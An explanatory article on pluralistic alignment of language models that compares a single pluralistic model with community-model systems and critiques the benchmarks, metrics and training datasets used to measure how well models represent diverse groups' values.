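# Representing diverse values with one language model or with many community models

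## The two designs and the three meanings of pluralism

Large language models learn to predict text from large amounts of human writing, and developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. People all over the world use the same few models, but they disagree about religion, family, politics and how to run a city. Pluralistic alignment is the branch of research that tries to make models reflect this disagreement instead of one averaged set of preferences. Developers can do this in two broad ways. They can train a single pluralistic model, which is one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) trained on data from many groups to represent them all. Or they can build a community model for each group, which is a language model, or a small add-on to one, that represents only that group, and then choose between these models or combine their outputs.

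*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets as an example. In its hypothetical city, 50 per cent of residents want to expand them broadly, 30 per cent want to expand them with exemptions, and 20 per cent want to keep current access. A cyclist, a shopkeeper who depends on deliveries and a resident with limited mobility might all put this question to the same chatbot.

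A single pluralistic model answers all of them from the same weights. It might set out the three positions for everybody, or it might answer from the standpoint of people with limited mobility once the third resident mentions that her mobility is limited. A system of community models would instead pass the question to a model trained on what shopkeepers write, another trained on what disabled residents write, and so on. One of these could reply directly, or a general model, the main model, could read all their replies and write the final answer. The residents might see much the same text either way, so they can't reliably tell which design produced it. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* that products which display several personas side by side typically run them all on one underlying model.

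LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system can perform its task almost perfectly and still serve one group of people at the expense of others.

### What counts as representing many values

A model could represent the residents' disagreement fairly in more than one way. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives the definitions that most later work uses.

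**Overton pluralism** is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to a question x, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if its output covers that whole set, either as a list or combined into one answer. On the streets question, it would give all three positions. But someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and deciding badly can create false balance, where a fringe claim is presented as equal to a well-supported one.

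In **steerable pluralism**, the user or developer names an attribute *a*, which may be a group, a school of thought or a particular value, and the model's answer to a query x must be consistent with *a* or follow from it. For example, a model asked to give priority to people with limited mobility should reason from that priority throughout its answer. The developer has to decide which attributes to allow, and an attribute as broad as a nationality can lead to stereotyped answers.

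Under **distributional pluralism**, a model should be as likely to give each answer to a question as the members of a chosen population are. Wu and Bodhwani write this as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where M is the model, H the humans, x the question, y an answer and g the population. Asked the streets question a thousand times, such a model would favour broad expansion in about 500 answers and leaving things alone in about 200. This suits a researcher who wants to pilot a survey, but the model will often express harmful opinions if they are common, and the developer must name the population in advance. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population that would be for a general product like ChatGPT, and leave the question open.

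A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A model might normally list all three positions in full but answer "expand broadly" whenever a user demands a single answer. It would satisfy the Overton definition, but its single answers would not match the 50/30/20 split. A model that gave only single answers, in exactly those proportions, would match the split but fail the Overton definition, because each resident who asked would see only one position.

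Steering can fail even when a model predicts the population average exactly. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other choose option A. The model swaps the two figures, so its prediction of 50 per cent for the whole population is exactly right, but its prediction for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points. A developer who checked only the total would miss the error. The model's answer also changes with the group's name, so a change in the answer does not prove that it has moved towards what the group thinks.

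Sorensen and colleagues doubt that a single model can always meet all three definitions, because covering every view may conflict with reproducing how common each one is. One solution is to let the system behave differently depending on the task. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), the best-known system of community models, takes this approach, with a separate mode for each kind of pluralism.

### Where a model's views come from

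Training has two main stages. In **pretraining**, the model learns to predict each next word in a vast body of text. The training objective, cross-entropy, penalises the model more the less probability it gave to the word that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. If half the writers who discuss a question take one side, training pushes the model towards taking that side about half the time. A pretrained model (a base model) therefore tends somewhat towards distributional pluralism with respect to the people who wrote its training text.

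**Post-training** turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with **supervised fine-tuning**, in which developers continue training on pairs of instructions and good responses. Next comes **preference optimisation**, in which people, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict people's preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative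 to the rejected one.

Ordinary preference optimisation does not reward a model for reflecting how common different opinions are. According to *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), the usual pipeline assumes that a few raters, working from one fixed list of values, can represent all users. Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on survey questions and found that the base models' answers were nearly always closer to the distribution of human answers. They tested models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3 generation, and they presented the idea that post-training narrows the range of opinions as a hypothesis that needs larger experiments. This narrowing may not affect every kind of pluralism. Ziems and colleagues cite an argument by Lake and colleagues that ordinary post-training is compatible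 with Overton pluralism, because a chat assistant's longer answers tend to include several perspectives anyway. Still, a developer who wants minority views to survive post-training has to preserve them deliberately, which leads to the choice between one model and many.

The remaining terms describe the tools for doing so:

- An **adapter** is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a model whose own weights stay frozen. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A typical weight matrix might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or almost 17 million numbers. LoRA leaves it alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which have about 131,000 numbers between them, under 1 per cent of the original. Developers can store many adapters cheaply and swap them on one base.
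- **Persona data** are training examples written from the standpoint of a described or surveyed person. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, made theirs from an international values survey: a language model read a respondent's demographic profile and answers, then wrote a realistic request for advice with one reply that fits the respondent's values and one that conflicts with them. Each such triplet is ready for DPO.
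- **Conditioning** means telling the model, in its input, whose view to express. It can be as light as the line "The user is from Brazil", or as heavy as a page of survey results.
- **Routing** is the choice of which model or adapter should handle a request. The component that makes the choice, the router, looks only at the request and decides before any of the candidate models has written a word.

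### A range of designs

The two approaches are the ends of a range, and much of the research lies between them.

A single model with no conditioning is at one end. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models of this kind in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. Their reward is higher when an answer covers a larger share of the human-reviewed viewpoints and when the viewpoints in the answer are more distinct from one another. After training, the models give several perspectives in reply to an ordinary question without being told to. With such a model, every resident who asks about the streets gets the same broad answer.

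The next design keeps one set of weights but conditions it on a group. The developer trains the model on persona data from all the groups, with a label or description attached to each example. When the model is used, the label determines which view it gives. The resident with limited mobility gets an answer from her own standpoint if the model learned something real about the people the label describes. Ziems and colleagues warn that models asked to simulate a demographic group tend to produce stereotypes.

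Further along, the developer freezes one base model and trains an adapter for each group. In *CoCoA* (2026), a project on cultural alignment, researchers trained one adapter for each of ten language settings. They note that the deployed system must then know which setting an input belongs to. This is clear from a request in Indonesian, but a question about car-free streets gives little indication of who is asking. The researchers also trained one adapter on all ten settings together, which removes the need to identify the setting but risks interference between settings. Agarwal and colleagues, who trained a separate version of their model for each country they tested, describe the same choice, "one globally conditioned model versus country-specific adapters", and decline to argue for either option.

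At the far end, separate community models supply text to a main model, as in *Modular Pluralism*. This design overlaps with the adapter design, because the community models in that system are themselves LoRA fine-tunes of one small open model. The difference is that a switchable adapter changes the model that answers the user, while a community model generates a plain-text comment that the main model receives as input. The main model's own weights stay unchanged.

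None of these designs is limited to one kind of pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani stress that the same mechanism can serve different aims. They cite a method that conditions a fixed model on one demographic group after another, then adds up the predictions to estimate a whole population's answers. This method pursues a distributional goal with a tool that most people associate with steering.

### What the proponents say

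Fu and colleagues argue for one model on practical grounds. A modular system has to run several models for every answer plus another to summarise them, which adds complexity and delay, whereas a single small model can learn to give many views by itself. One set of weights is also simpler to test and update. A model trained on data from everybody also learns shared knowledge only once. Most of what anyone needs to discuss car-free streets, such as how deliveries work or what exemptions a city might grant, is the same whoever is asking. Wu and Bodhwani observe that partial pooling, which uses information from other groups to improve estimates for a group with few respondents, can make those estimates more stable, so long as the analyst is open about the assumptions. They add that a faithful system must preserve agreement between groups as well as disagreement. Training models separately does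 not ensure that they agree where their communities do.

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025), several of whom also built *Modular Pluralism*, make the fullest case for the opposite view in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*. They argue that the web text behind today's models is already diverse, yet the models still reinforce its majority views, so training a single model on more data will not solve the problem. They also object that a single model concentrates control in one team of developers, usually at a large company with little commercial reason to serve small groups. With separate models, each community could contribute one built to its own priorities and keep its private data to itself. If a group turns out to be missing, someone can train a model for it and add it without retraining the others.

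Feng and colleagues concede that communities could also pool their data to train one shared model. They reply that people in open-source AI already habitually share finished models, and that the companies able to train the largest models have competitive reasons to keep development closed. This reply addresses only incentives. The case for a single model depends on whether one set of weights, given the right data and labels, could keep the groups' views distinct, and the reply leaves that question open.

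Some communities may be unable to use the separate control that this design promises. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the people whom current models represent worst are often the least able to train a model of their own. In *Modular Pluralism*, the researchers built the default community models from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media posts, and no community controlled any of them. Being able to add a model easily also helps only after someone notices that a group is missing. Wu and Bodhwani write that modularity moves the problem of coverage to an earlier stage, since no weighting of the existing models can restore a group that has none.

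## Setting the target and choosing the measures

Researchers must turn the three kinds of pluralism into tests before they can say which design represents people better. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim about pluralism is testable only if it specifies the kind of pluralism and the people whose judgements define success. A national average and an average for one age group are different targets, even when both come from the same survey.

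*Modular Pluralism* assembled six tests from four existing datasets, and much of the work on community models relies on them. Two measure coverage, two measure steering and two measure distributions. Newer tests draw on what people voluntarily wrote or voted for.

### Covering the range of views

Value Kaleidoscope is a collection of everyday and political situations, each with a list of relevant values and a short explanation of why each value is relevant. For "taking down 4chan", one of the values is free speech. The model under test comments on the situation. A small classifier, called an entailment model, then predicts whether each sentence of the comment entails each explanation, contradicts it or does neither. A value counts as covered if entailment is the most probable prediction for at least one sentence. Value coverage is the share of listed values that the comment covers, averaged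 over 3,132 situations.

The second coverage test compares pairs of answers instead of using a fixed list. Five people judged 100 pairs and GPT-4 judged 600, choosing the answer in each pair that better reflected pluralistic values.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, object that neither test establishes which viewpoints people actually hold. They recruited 1,208 people who resembled the US population and gave each of them three of 60 contested questions. The participants wrote down their own view, voted on one another's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented them. The researchers then grouped people with similar voting patterns into viewpoints. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4, and the score is

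coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ all viewpoints found.

The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. Suppose an answer represents only the call for stricter laws, which about 61 per cent of participants held, and one mixed position, which about 5 per cent held. It covers two of the six viewpoints, so it scores 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its number of supporters raises the score to 0.66. The unweighted score protects small groups, but it depends on how finely the researchers divide opinion. If they had split the majority into two groups and the same answer satisfied both, it would have scored three out of seven, or 0.43.

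A model can raise its coverage score by listing positions that nobody holds, so Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to report validity too, which is the share of the model's viewpoints that real people support. *DOCKET* (2026) similarly compares AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with real ones on content, framing and style. It measures how much of the human material the model reproduces (recall) and how much of the model's material matches something human (precision). Value coverage on Value Kaleidoscope is reported without a measure like validity or precision.

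### Steering towards a value or a group

Value Kaleidoscope also supplies a steering test made up of 21,840 pairs of a value and a situation, each with a correct label. For each pair, the model must classify the value as supporting the action, opposing it or going either way. The researchers report both accuracy and balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each label so that a model can't do well by always giving the most common one. The test measures whether a model can reason from a value, not whether it has accurate information about what any group of people thinks.

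OpinionQA comes closer to that. It contains answers to US surveys, broken down by attributes such as party, religion and income. The prompt gives the model one attribute, for example a political party, and the model is scored as correct if its most probable answer is the most common one among people with that attribute. *Modular Pluralism* used 22,378 OpinionQA items.

Neither test shows how far a label moved the model. For that, Wu and Bodhwani suggest subtracting two distances:

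Δ = D(model without the label, group) − D(model with the label, group)

D can be any measure of the gap between two sets of answers. A positive Δ means the label brought the model's answers closer to the group's.

Other researchers test finer control. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a benchmark that labels every possible response for every value, so that a tester can ask for any trade-off between values. Its researchers found no existing benchmark of this kind, so they made one by relabelling two datasets. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) ask for a value at a chosen strength and check whether the text expresses it that strongly.

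### Matching a population's answers

GlobalOpinionQA contains national results from the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes surveys. The test compares the probability that a model gives each answer option with the share of a country's respondents who chose it. *Modular Pluralism* describes its 28,763 test items as survey questions, but *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which uses the same set, explains that they are 2,088 questions paired with different countries. The set therefore covers far fewer topics than its size suggests. The prompt names the country, so the test measures how well the model can be steered between countries as well as how closely it matches the distribution of answers within each one. It can't detect whether the model misrepresents a minority within a country.

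The usual score is the Jensen–Shannon distance. To compare the people's distribution P with the model's distribution Q, one takes the midpoint M = ½(P + Q) and calculates

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / M(y)].

The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). With base-2 logarithms, both range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

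The second distributional test uses MoralChoice, a set of moral dilemmas with two possible actions each. Where the right action is clear, the target is [1, 0], so the model should put all its probability on that action. Where the dilemma is ambiguous, the target is [0.5, 0.5], which assumes that uncertainty should look like an even split. People might split 80 to 20 on an ambiguous dilemma, and a model that reproduced their split would score worse than one that split evenly.

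Scores from different papers can be compared directly only if they use the same units. The distances in *Modular Pluralism* appear to use natural logarithms. One very confident model scores 0.463 on the ambiguous dilemmas, where the maximum would be 0.465 with natural logarithms and 0.558 with base 2.

National surveys provide little information about small communities. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) contains 12,149 test items from 6,919 Reddit communities. Each item has a description of the community, a post and about four comments on it. In separate tasks, the model must pick the comment the community would prefer, predict how support divides among the comments, write a reply in the community's style, and identify which community produced a given pattern of votes. For the division of support, Lin and Wei report the divergence, the model's accuracy in naming the top comment, and Kendall's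 τ, which measures how well the model's ranking of the comments matches the community's (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none).

Lin and Wei had to estimate their human data because Reddit publishes only a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes. A score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 and 95. They infer the missing counts from the score and the post's overall share of upvotes. These estimates measure the relative popularity of comments, which is not quite the share of members who hold each view, since one member can upvote several comments.

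### A worked example

Suppose a question has two answers, A and B. Community 1 is 60 per cent of the population and answers A 90 per cent of the time. Community 2 is the other 40 per cent and answers A 20 per cent of the time. The whole population then answers A 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62 per cent of the time.

Take a model that always answers A. Its distribution is (1, 0), the population's is (0.62, 0.38), and the midpoint is (0.81, 0.19). In base 2:

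- KL(population‖M) = 0.62 log₂(0.62/0.81) + 0.38 log₂(0.38/0.19) ≈ 0.141
- KL(model‖M) = log₂(1/0.81) ≈ 0.304
- JSD = ½(0.141 + 0.304) ≈ 0.222, and the distance is √0.222 ≈ 0.47

The table repeats the calculation for four other models and for each community separately.

| How the model answers | Distance from whole population | Distance from community 1 | Distance from community 2 | Commonest answers it gets right |
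|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 1 of 2 |
| A 62% of the time, to everyone | 0 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 1 of 2 |
| A 50% of the time, to everyone | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.27 | No top answer |
| Always A for community 1, always B for community 2 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 2 of 2 |
| A 90% of the time for community 1, 20% for community 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 |

The model that answers A 62 per cent of the time to everyone matches the population's answers exactly but misrepresents community 2 when steered towards it. If a member of that community asks it to answer as her neighbours would, its most probable answer is A, although four in five of them would say B.

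The fourth model leaves out the 20% of community 2 who would answer A and the 10% of community 1 who would answer B. It still does very well on both of the usual measures, because it gets each community's most common answer right and is only 0.02 from the population as a whole. A test scored like OpinionQA does not distinguish it from the last model, which represents everybody correctly. Only the distances within each community show the difference between the two models.

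Wu and Bodhwani cite a measure called Cultural Divergence Preservation that tests for both errors, which are called flattening and caricature. The real gap between these communities is 70 percentage points. The second model reduces it to zero, which is flattening, and the fourth exaggerates it to 100, which is caricature.

Scoring each community separately takes more data. If a survey reached only 20 members of community 2, its estimate of 20 per cent would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so small differences between models could not be distinguished from sampling error. Even a small distance between the predicted and actual distributions can hide a missing opinion. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group that splits 70/20/10 over three answers and a model that predicts 70/30/0. The model misplaces only a tenth of the probability, but it gives no probability to an answer that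 one person in ten chose.

### Longer answers and unreliable judges

Value coverage tends to rise with the length of the answer. Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) counted the sentences in answers from eight models, each used in four ways, on *VITAL*, a health benchmark drawn partly from the same datasets. Models instructed to be pluralistic averaged about 13 sentences per answer and covered 30 per cent of the values. With the *Modular Pluralism* method, they averaged between eight and nine sentences and covered 20 per cent. Across all 32 combinations of model and method, the correlation between sentence count and coverage works out at about 0.81.

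Part of this may be an artefact of the scoring. The entailment model checks one sentence at a time, so an answer with more sentences has more chances to match a value. If each sentence had a 3 per cent chance of matching a given value by accident, an answer of nine sentences would have a 24 per cent chance of at least one match, and an answer of thirteen would have a 33 per cent chance. Shetty and colleagues also noticed that the main model in the modular system sometimes packs several arguments into one sentence, which may lower its entailment score. When comparing modular answers with prompted ones, human annotators were more favourable to the modular answers than the GPT judge was.

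Still, a longer answer may discuss more values, and length doesn't fully explain the differences in coverage. In the same data, ChatGPT covered 27 per cent of the values in about nine sentences, while Llama 2 13B covered 19 per cent in almost fourteen. Comparing answers of equal length would help to separate the two explanations. Until then, value coverage probably underrates systems that summarise, including most that combine community models.

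The choice of judge also affects the score. When *Modular Pluralism* replaced the entailment model it used as a judge, the measured coverage of its system with the chat version of ChatGPT rose from 29 to 55 per cent, though the system stayed ahead of the alternatives with both judges.

Kim and colleagues found much the same with language models as judges. Several models rated how strongly a text expresses a value, from −10 for strong opposition to 10 for strong support. They disagreed 48 per cent of the time about whether the text was for or against the value. When they ranked texts against each other instead, disagreement fell to 29 per cent, which is still high. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports that language models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a text, which could distort any test that relies on a model to count them.

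Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their automated judge with their human participants and found that the two ranked the models similarly (a rank correlation of 0.88). But a judge's instructions can change what it measures. Fu and colleagues ran the same 60 questions with a modified prompt that gives credit if a person's view appears anywhere in a broad answer, and they treat the result as an adjusted test that doesn't replace the original. Scores from the two prompts shouldn't be reported in the same column of a table.

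### Spreading the probability

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Chat models usually have low entropy, meaning they put nearly all their probability on one option. On a contested question, almost anything that makes such a model less certain will bring it closer to the survey results, whether or not it has learned anything about the people surveyed. In the worked example, the model that answers at random is much closer to the population than the one that always picks A. The random model is even closer to community 2 (0.27) than a model that always gives that community's majority answer (0.33).

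This affects the comparison between designs because *Modular Pluralism* averages the answer distributions from its community models. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average entropy of its parts, so the method automatically raises entropy wherever the community models shift the main model's answers in different directions. On OpinionQA, the modular method raised the entropy of the chat version of ChatGPT from 0.40 to 0.71. Shetty and colleagues measured a larger rise on their health questions, from 0.32 to 1.06.

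*Modular Pluralism* argues that the system isn't using entropy as a shortcut, because the base model's entropy hardly changed on OpinionQA (1.07 before and 1.06 after). This is a fair defence of the results for base models, but the question remains open for chat models. One could settle it by raising the single model's temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy equals the modular system's, and then comparing the distances.

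Lin and Wei's results show how misleading a low distance can be. Of the 17 models they tested, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest divergence from the communities' votes, 0.113. But its Kendall's τ was 0.009, so its ranking of the comments had almost nothing to do with the communities' ranking. It named the top comment less than 10 per cent of the time, while random guessing among four comments would succeed about 25 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 may have predicted a nearly even split every time. Because the votes are widely spread, with an average entropy of 1.54 bits against a maximum of 2 for four equally popular comments, such predictions would give a low divergence. They would also give a very low accuracy if the scoring treats ties as errors.

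### From multiple choice to written answers

Most chatbot users read the model's written answers and never see the probabilities it assigns to multiple-choice options. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that tests of models' opinions are mostly multiple choice and leave open-ended requests untested. Even for multiple-choice questions, Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating a model's probabilities, its sampled answers and the percentages it states when asked as the same measurement.

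In Lin and Wei's benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 was the worst model at the multiple-choice task of naming a community's top comment, but it received the highest rating for writing replies in a community's style. Qwen2.5-72B was among the best at naming the top comment but received a below-average rating for its writing. Three language models judged the writing, and they may have rewarded good prose more than fidelity to the community. Even so, a developer can't assume that the model with the best multiple-choice score will also write the most representative answers.

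Conversation also exposes a model's answer to influences that a bare survey question leaves out. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks real online discussions into separate claims and counts how many of them a model's answer covers. The models cover fewer of the other views when the user reveals a belief. This finding is relevant to any design that learns who is asking in order to steer its answer.

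Distributions are harder to measure in free text because there are no fixed options to count. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) groups the sentences of human and model book reviews by what they discuss, then groups the reviews by their mix of topics. It calculates an Overton score, which is the share of groups that the model reaches, and a distributional score, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human proportions. Both scores depend on the grouping. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares model outputs with individual human responses without predefined categories, so it can detect events, relationships and ways of expression that people include in their writing and models leave out.

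## Preparing data that carries real differences in values

To learn that two groups disagree, a model needs training data that contains cases where they do. If the examples differ only in names and phrasing, neither a single pluralistic model nor a set of community models can recover the disagreement. Developers have four main sources of data: invented descriptions of people, survey answers, people's choices between chatbot answers, and text that communities wrote for themselves.

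### Invented people

The cheapest method is to have a language model invent people. *Polypersona* (2025) describes PersonaHub, Tencent AI Lab's collection of about a billion descriptions of people, derived from web data. A developer gives a language model one description and asks it to write what that person might ask or answer. Real records can rarely replace these invented people because the large existing datasets are too fragmented to reconstruct whole people, as *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) points out.

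One PersonaHub entry describes a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers. It doesn't include her views on religion or taxes, so the model that writes her replies has to guess them, and such guesses tend to be skewed in one direction. In *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), five language models invented people to fit answers to personality questionnaires. All five tended to produce young, educated, white, heterosexual Westerners with centrist or progressive politics and secular or Christian beliefs. Invented data is therefore most likely to leave out the people whom pluralistic training is supposed to add.

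Longer descriptions might help. *DeepPersona* (2025) generates much fuller profiles, and its invented "national citizens" deviated 17 per cent less from real results on a personality test than citizens simulated by a language model did. But a personality test does not measure opinions, and detail does little to make the text more varied. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) had models answer 100 creative-writing prompts as each of 100 people described in PersonaHub. They then repeated this with each description cut to its first clause, such as "a PR manager".

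One of their measures is the compression ratio, which is how many times smaller a text becomes when software compresses it. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a lower ratio means more varied wording. For DeepSeek-V3, the ratio was 2.36 without a persona, 2.30 with the short descriptions and 2.27 with the full ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 2.77 without a persona and 2.71 with either kind of description. Telling Llama to keep its answers to about the length of human ones, without a persona, lowered the ratio more, to 2.57. Kambhatla and colleagues also found that questions generated from PersonaHub were more repetitive than questions people had written.

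These figures measure variety in wording, not in values. "The council should close Mill Street to cars" and "The council should not close Mill Street to cars" are opposite recommendations, but they share nearly every word, so a measure of repetition counts them almost as duplicates. A fisherman and a banker might both recommend a compromise in almost entirely different words. Kambhatla and colleagues acknowledge that they hardly measured differences in meaning. To find out whether a dataset contains disagreement, a developer has to record what each reply recommends and compare the recommendations between groups.

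### From survey answers to training examples

Survey answers remove much of the guessing, but "strongly agree" is not something a chatbot can usefully learn to say. PLURAL, the dataset that Agarwal and colleagues built, turns such answers into conversations. The pipeline has six steps:

1. The researchers start from the Integrated Values Survey, which joins the World Values Survey to its European counterpart. It contains the answers of 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories, with national samples that typically include at least 1,200 people.
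2. They put back together the questions that interviewers had asked as a set, such as a list of qualities that children should learn. This gives 59 groups of questions.
3. They keep only the groups about how people ought to behave or what goals are worth pursuing. Two researchers labelled each group as prescriptive ("children should be obedient"), descriptive (whether an election is rigged) or primitive (belief in God), using categories from the psychologist Milton Rokeach. They kept 35 groups that at least one of them had called prescriptive, added six after a review and dropped 18, which left 41.
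4. They draw 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the country's mix of sex, age and education.
5. For each respondent and each group of questions, a language model writes five triplets, each made up of a request for advice, a preferred reply and a dispreferred one. The instructions ask for specific situations and tell the model to take sides.
6. A second prompt expands each short reply into a full answer without changing its position.

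In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against it and suggests reporting the danger through official channels. The pipeline does not filter values on moral grounds, so if a respondent said that bribery can be justified, the preferred reply defends bribery.

Agarwal and colleagues report a total of roughly 500,000 triplets, but the numbers in the steps multiply to 20 × 100 × 41 × 5 = 410,000. The lower figure better fits the training sets for the five countries they tested, which have 17,400 to 18,900 rows each after filtering.

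This process leaves out some people and beliefs. The third step removes most questions about faith itself, so a devout respondent's religion enters only through her opinions about conduct. The sample of 100 reliably matches a country on sex, age and education, but not on religion, ethnicity or region. A minority making up 3 per cent of the population would have about three members in the sample, and roughly one sample in twenty would have none. All the text is in English, which keeps differences in language from obscuring differences in values, but also removes the words most of these people would use to argue.

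The researchers chose at random among three models from different companies to write each example, so that no single model's habits would dominate. Work on ordinary question answering supports this choice. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on answers from one model, from several models or from people, then measured the perplexity of its output under the original Llama. Higher perplexity means less predictable text. Perplexity was 1.30 before this training, 1.26 after training on one model's answers, 1.38 after training on several models' answers and 2.68 after training on human answers. Mixing models therefore recovered only a small part of the breadth of human writing.

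### Checking that the values survived

A language model wrote every PLURAL example, so the examples might not have preserved the respondents' values. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with a classifier that predicts whether a respondent comes from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe. The classifier was right 89.4 per cent of the time when given the original survey answers, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

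For the generated data, they converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They subtracted the dispreferred reply's embedding from the preferred reply's and averaged the results for each respondent. The classifier was then right 78.0 per cent of the time. The subtraction should cancel local details that both replies share, such as a place name, but not those that appear in only one. High accuracy doesn't rule out caricature, because a dataset of national stereotypes would be very easy to classify.

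To address that worry, the researchers ran a second check, measuring how far apart the respondents within each country were in the survey and in the generated data. After they put both on the same scale, the two sets of distances differed by about 5 per cent of the average distance. The generated people are therefore about as varied as the real ones, though this doesn't show that each person kept the right views. To check that, the researchers read 50 triplets and judged 49 faithful to the respondent's answers. With such a small sample, the true error rate could be as high as about one in ten. They also found a few cultural mistakes, including a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

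The most informative test compares PLURAL with data based on invented people. Agarwal and colleagues selected the roughly 1,300 PersonaHub descriptions that mention India and ran them through the same two writing stages with the same models. They then trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 of the resulting examples and another on 5,000 Indian examples from PLURAL. Both copies answered 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a separate study of managers in 62 societies, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions. The error is the average gap between the model's scores and India's.

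The untrained model's error was 1.304. Training on PersonaHub data cut it by 7.0 per cent, and training on the same amount of survey-grounded data cut it by 18.1 per cent. The full Indian portion of PLURAL cut it by 27.7 per cent. Real answers appear to be more useful than plausible descriptions, at least for one country and one small model. But some of the advantage may come from the survey examples starting with questions about values, whereas the PersonaHub examples started only with a description. Researchers could measure how much by giving PersonaHub's people the survey questions and having a model invent their answers.

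### Asking people to choose between answers

Preference datasets directly record which chatbot answers people want, which surveys about topics such as obedience or bribery do not. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. The participants described their values and how they thought an AI should behave, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, partly on topics that mattered to them or that divide their communities. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale.

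Each rating has an anonymous code linking it to the person's profile, so a developer can train on any subgroup or even one individual, which is why *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the collection for personalised fine-tuning. The survey also gives a reason to want pluralism. Most participants agreed that an AI should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100, but when Kirk and colleagues asked whether it should reflect their own values, the answers varied widely around an average of 54.

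PRISM's participants came from 75 countries, but all spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Agarwal and colleagues counted nine people from India, nine from Japan, one from Brazil and none from Zimbabwe. One participant is too few to train a Brazilian community model, and a single model would learn no more about Brazil from the same data.

Community Alignment is larger than PRISM but covers fewer countries. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. The median participant made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same prompt. They can't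 do this with PRISM because it has only one rater per prompt.

Zhang and colleagues report that this collection also leaves some people out. Participants needed some English to follow the instructions. Many over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69 per cent of participants were men and 74 per cent were under 35. The researchers provide subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance them by education.

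### Offering answers that really differ

People can express a preference only among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, a religious user still has to pick one, and the model can't learn from her choice that she wanted a reply that draws on her faith.

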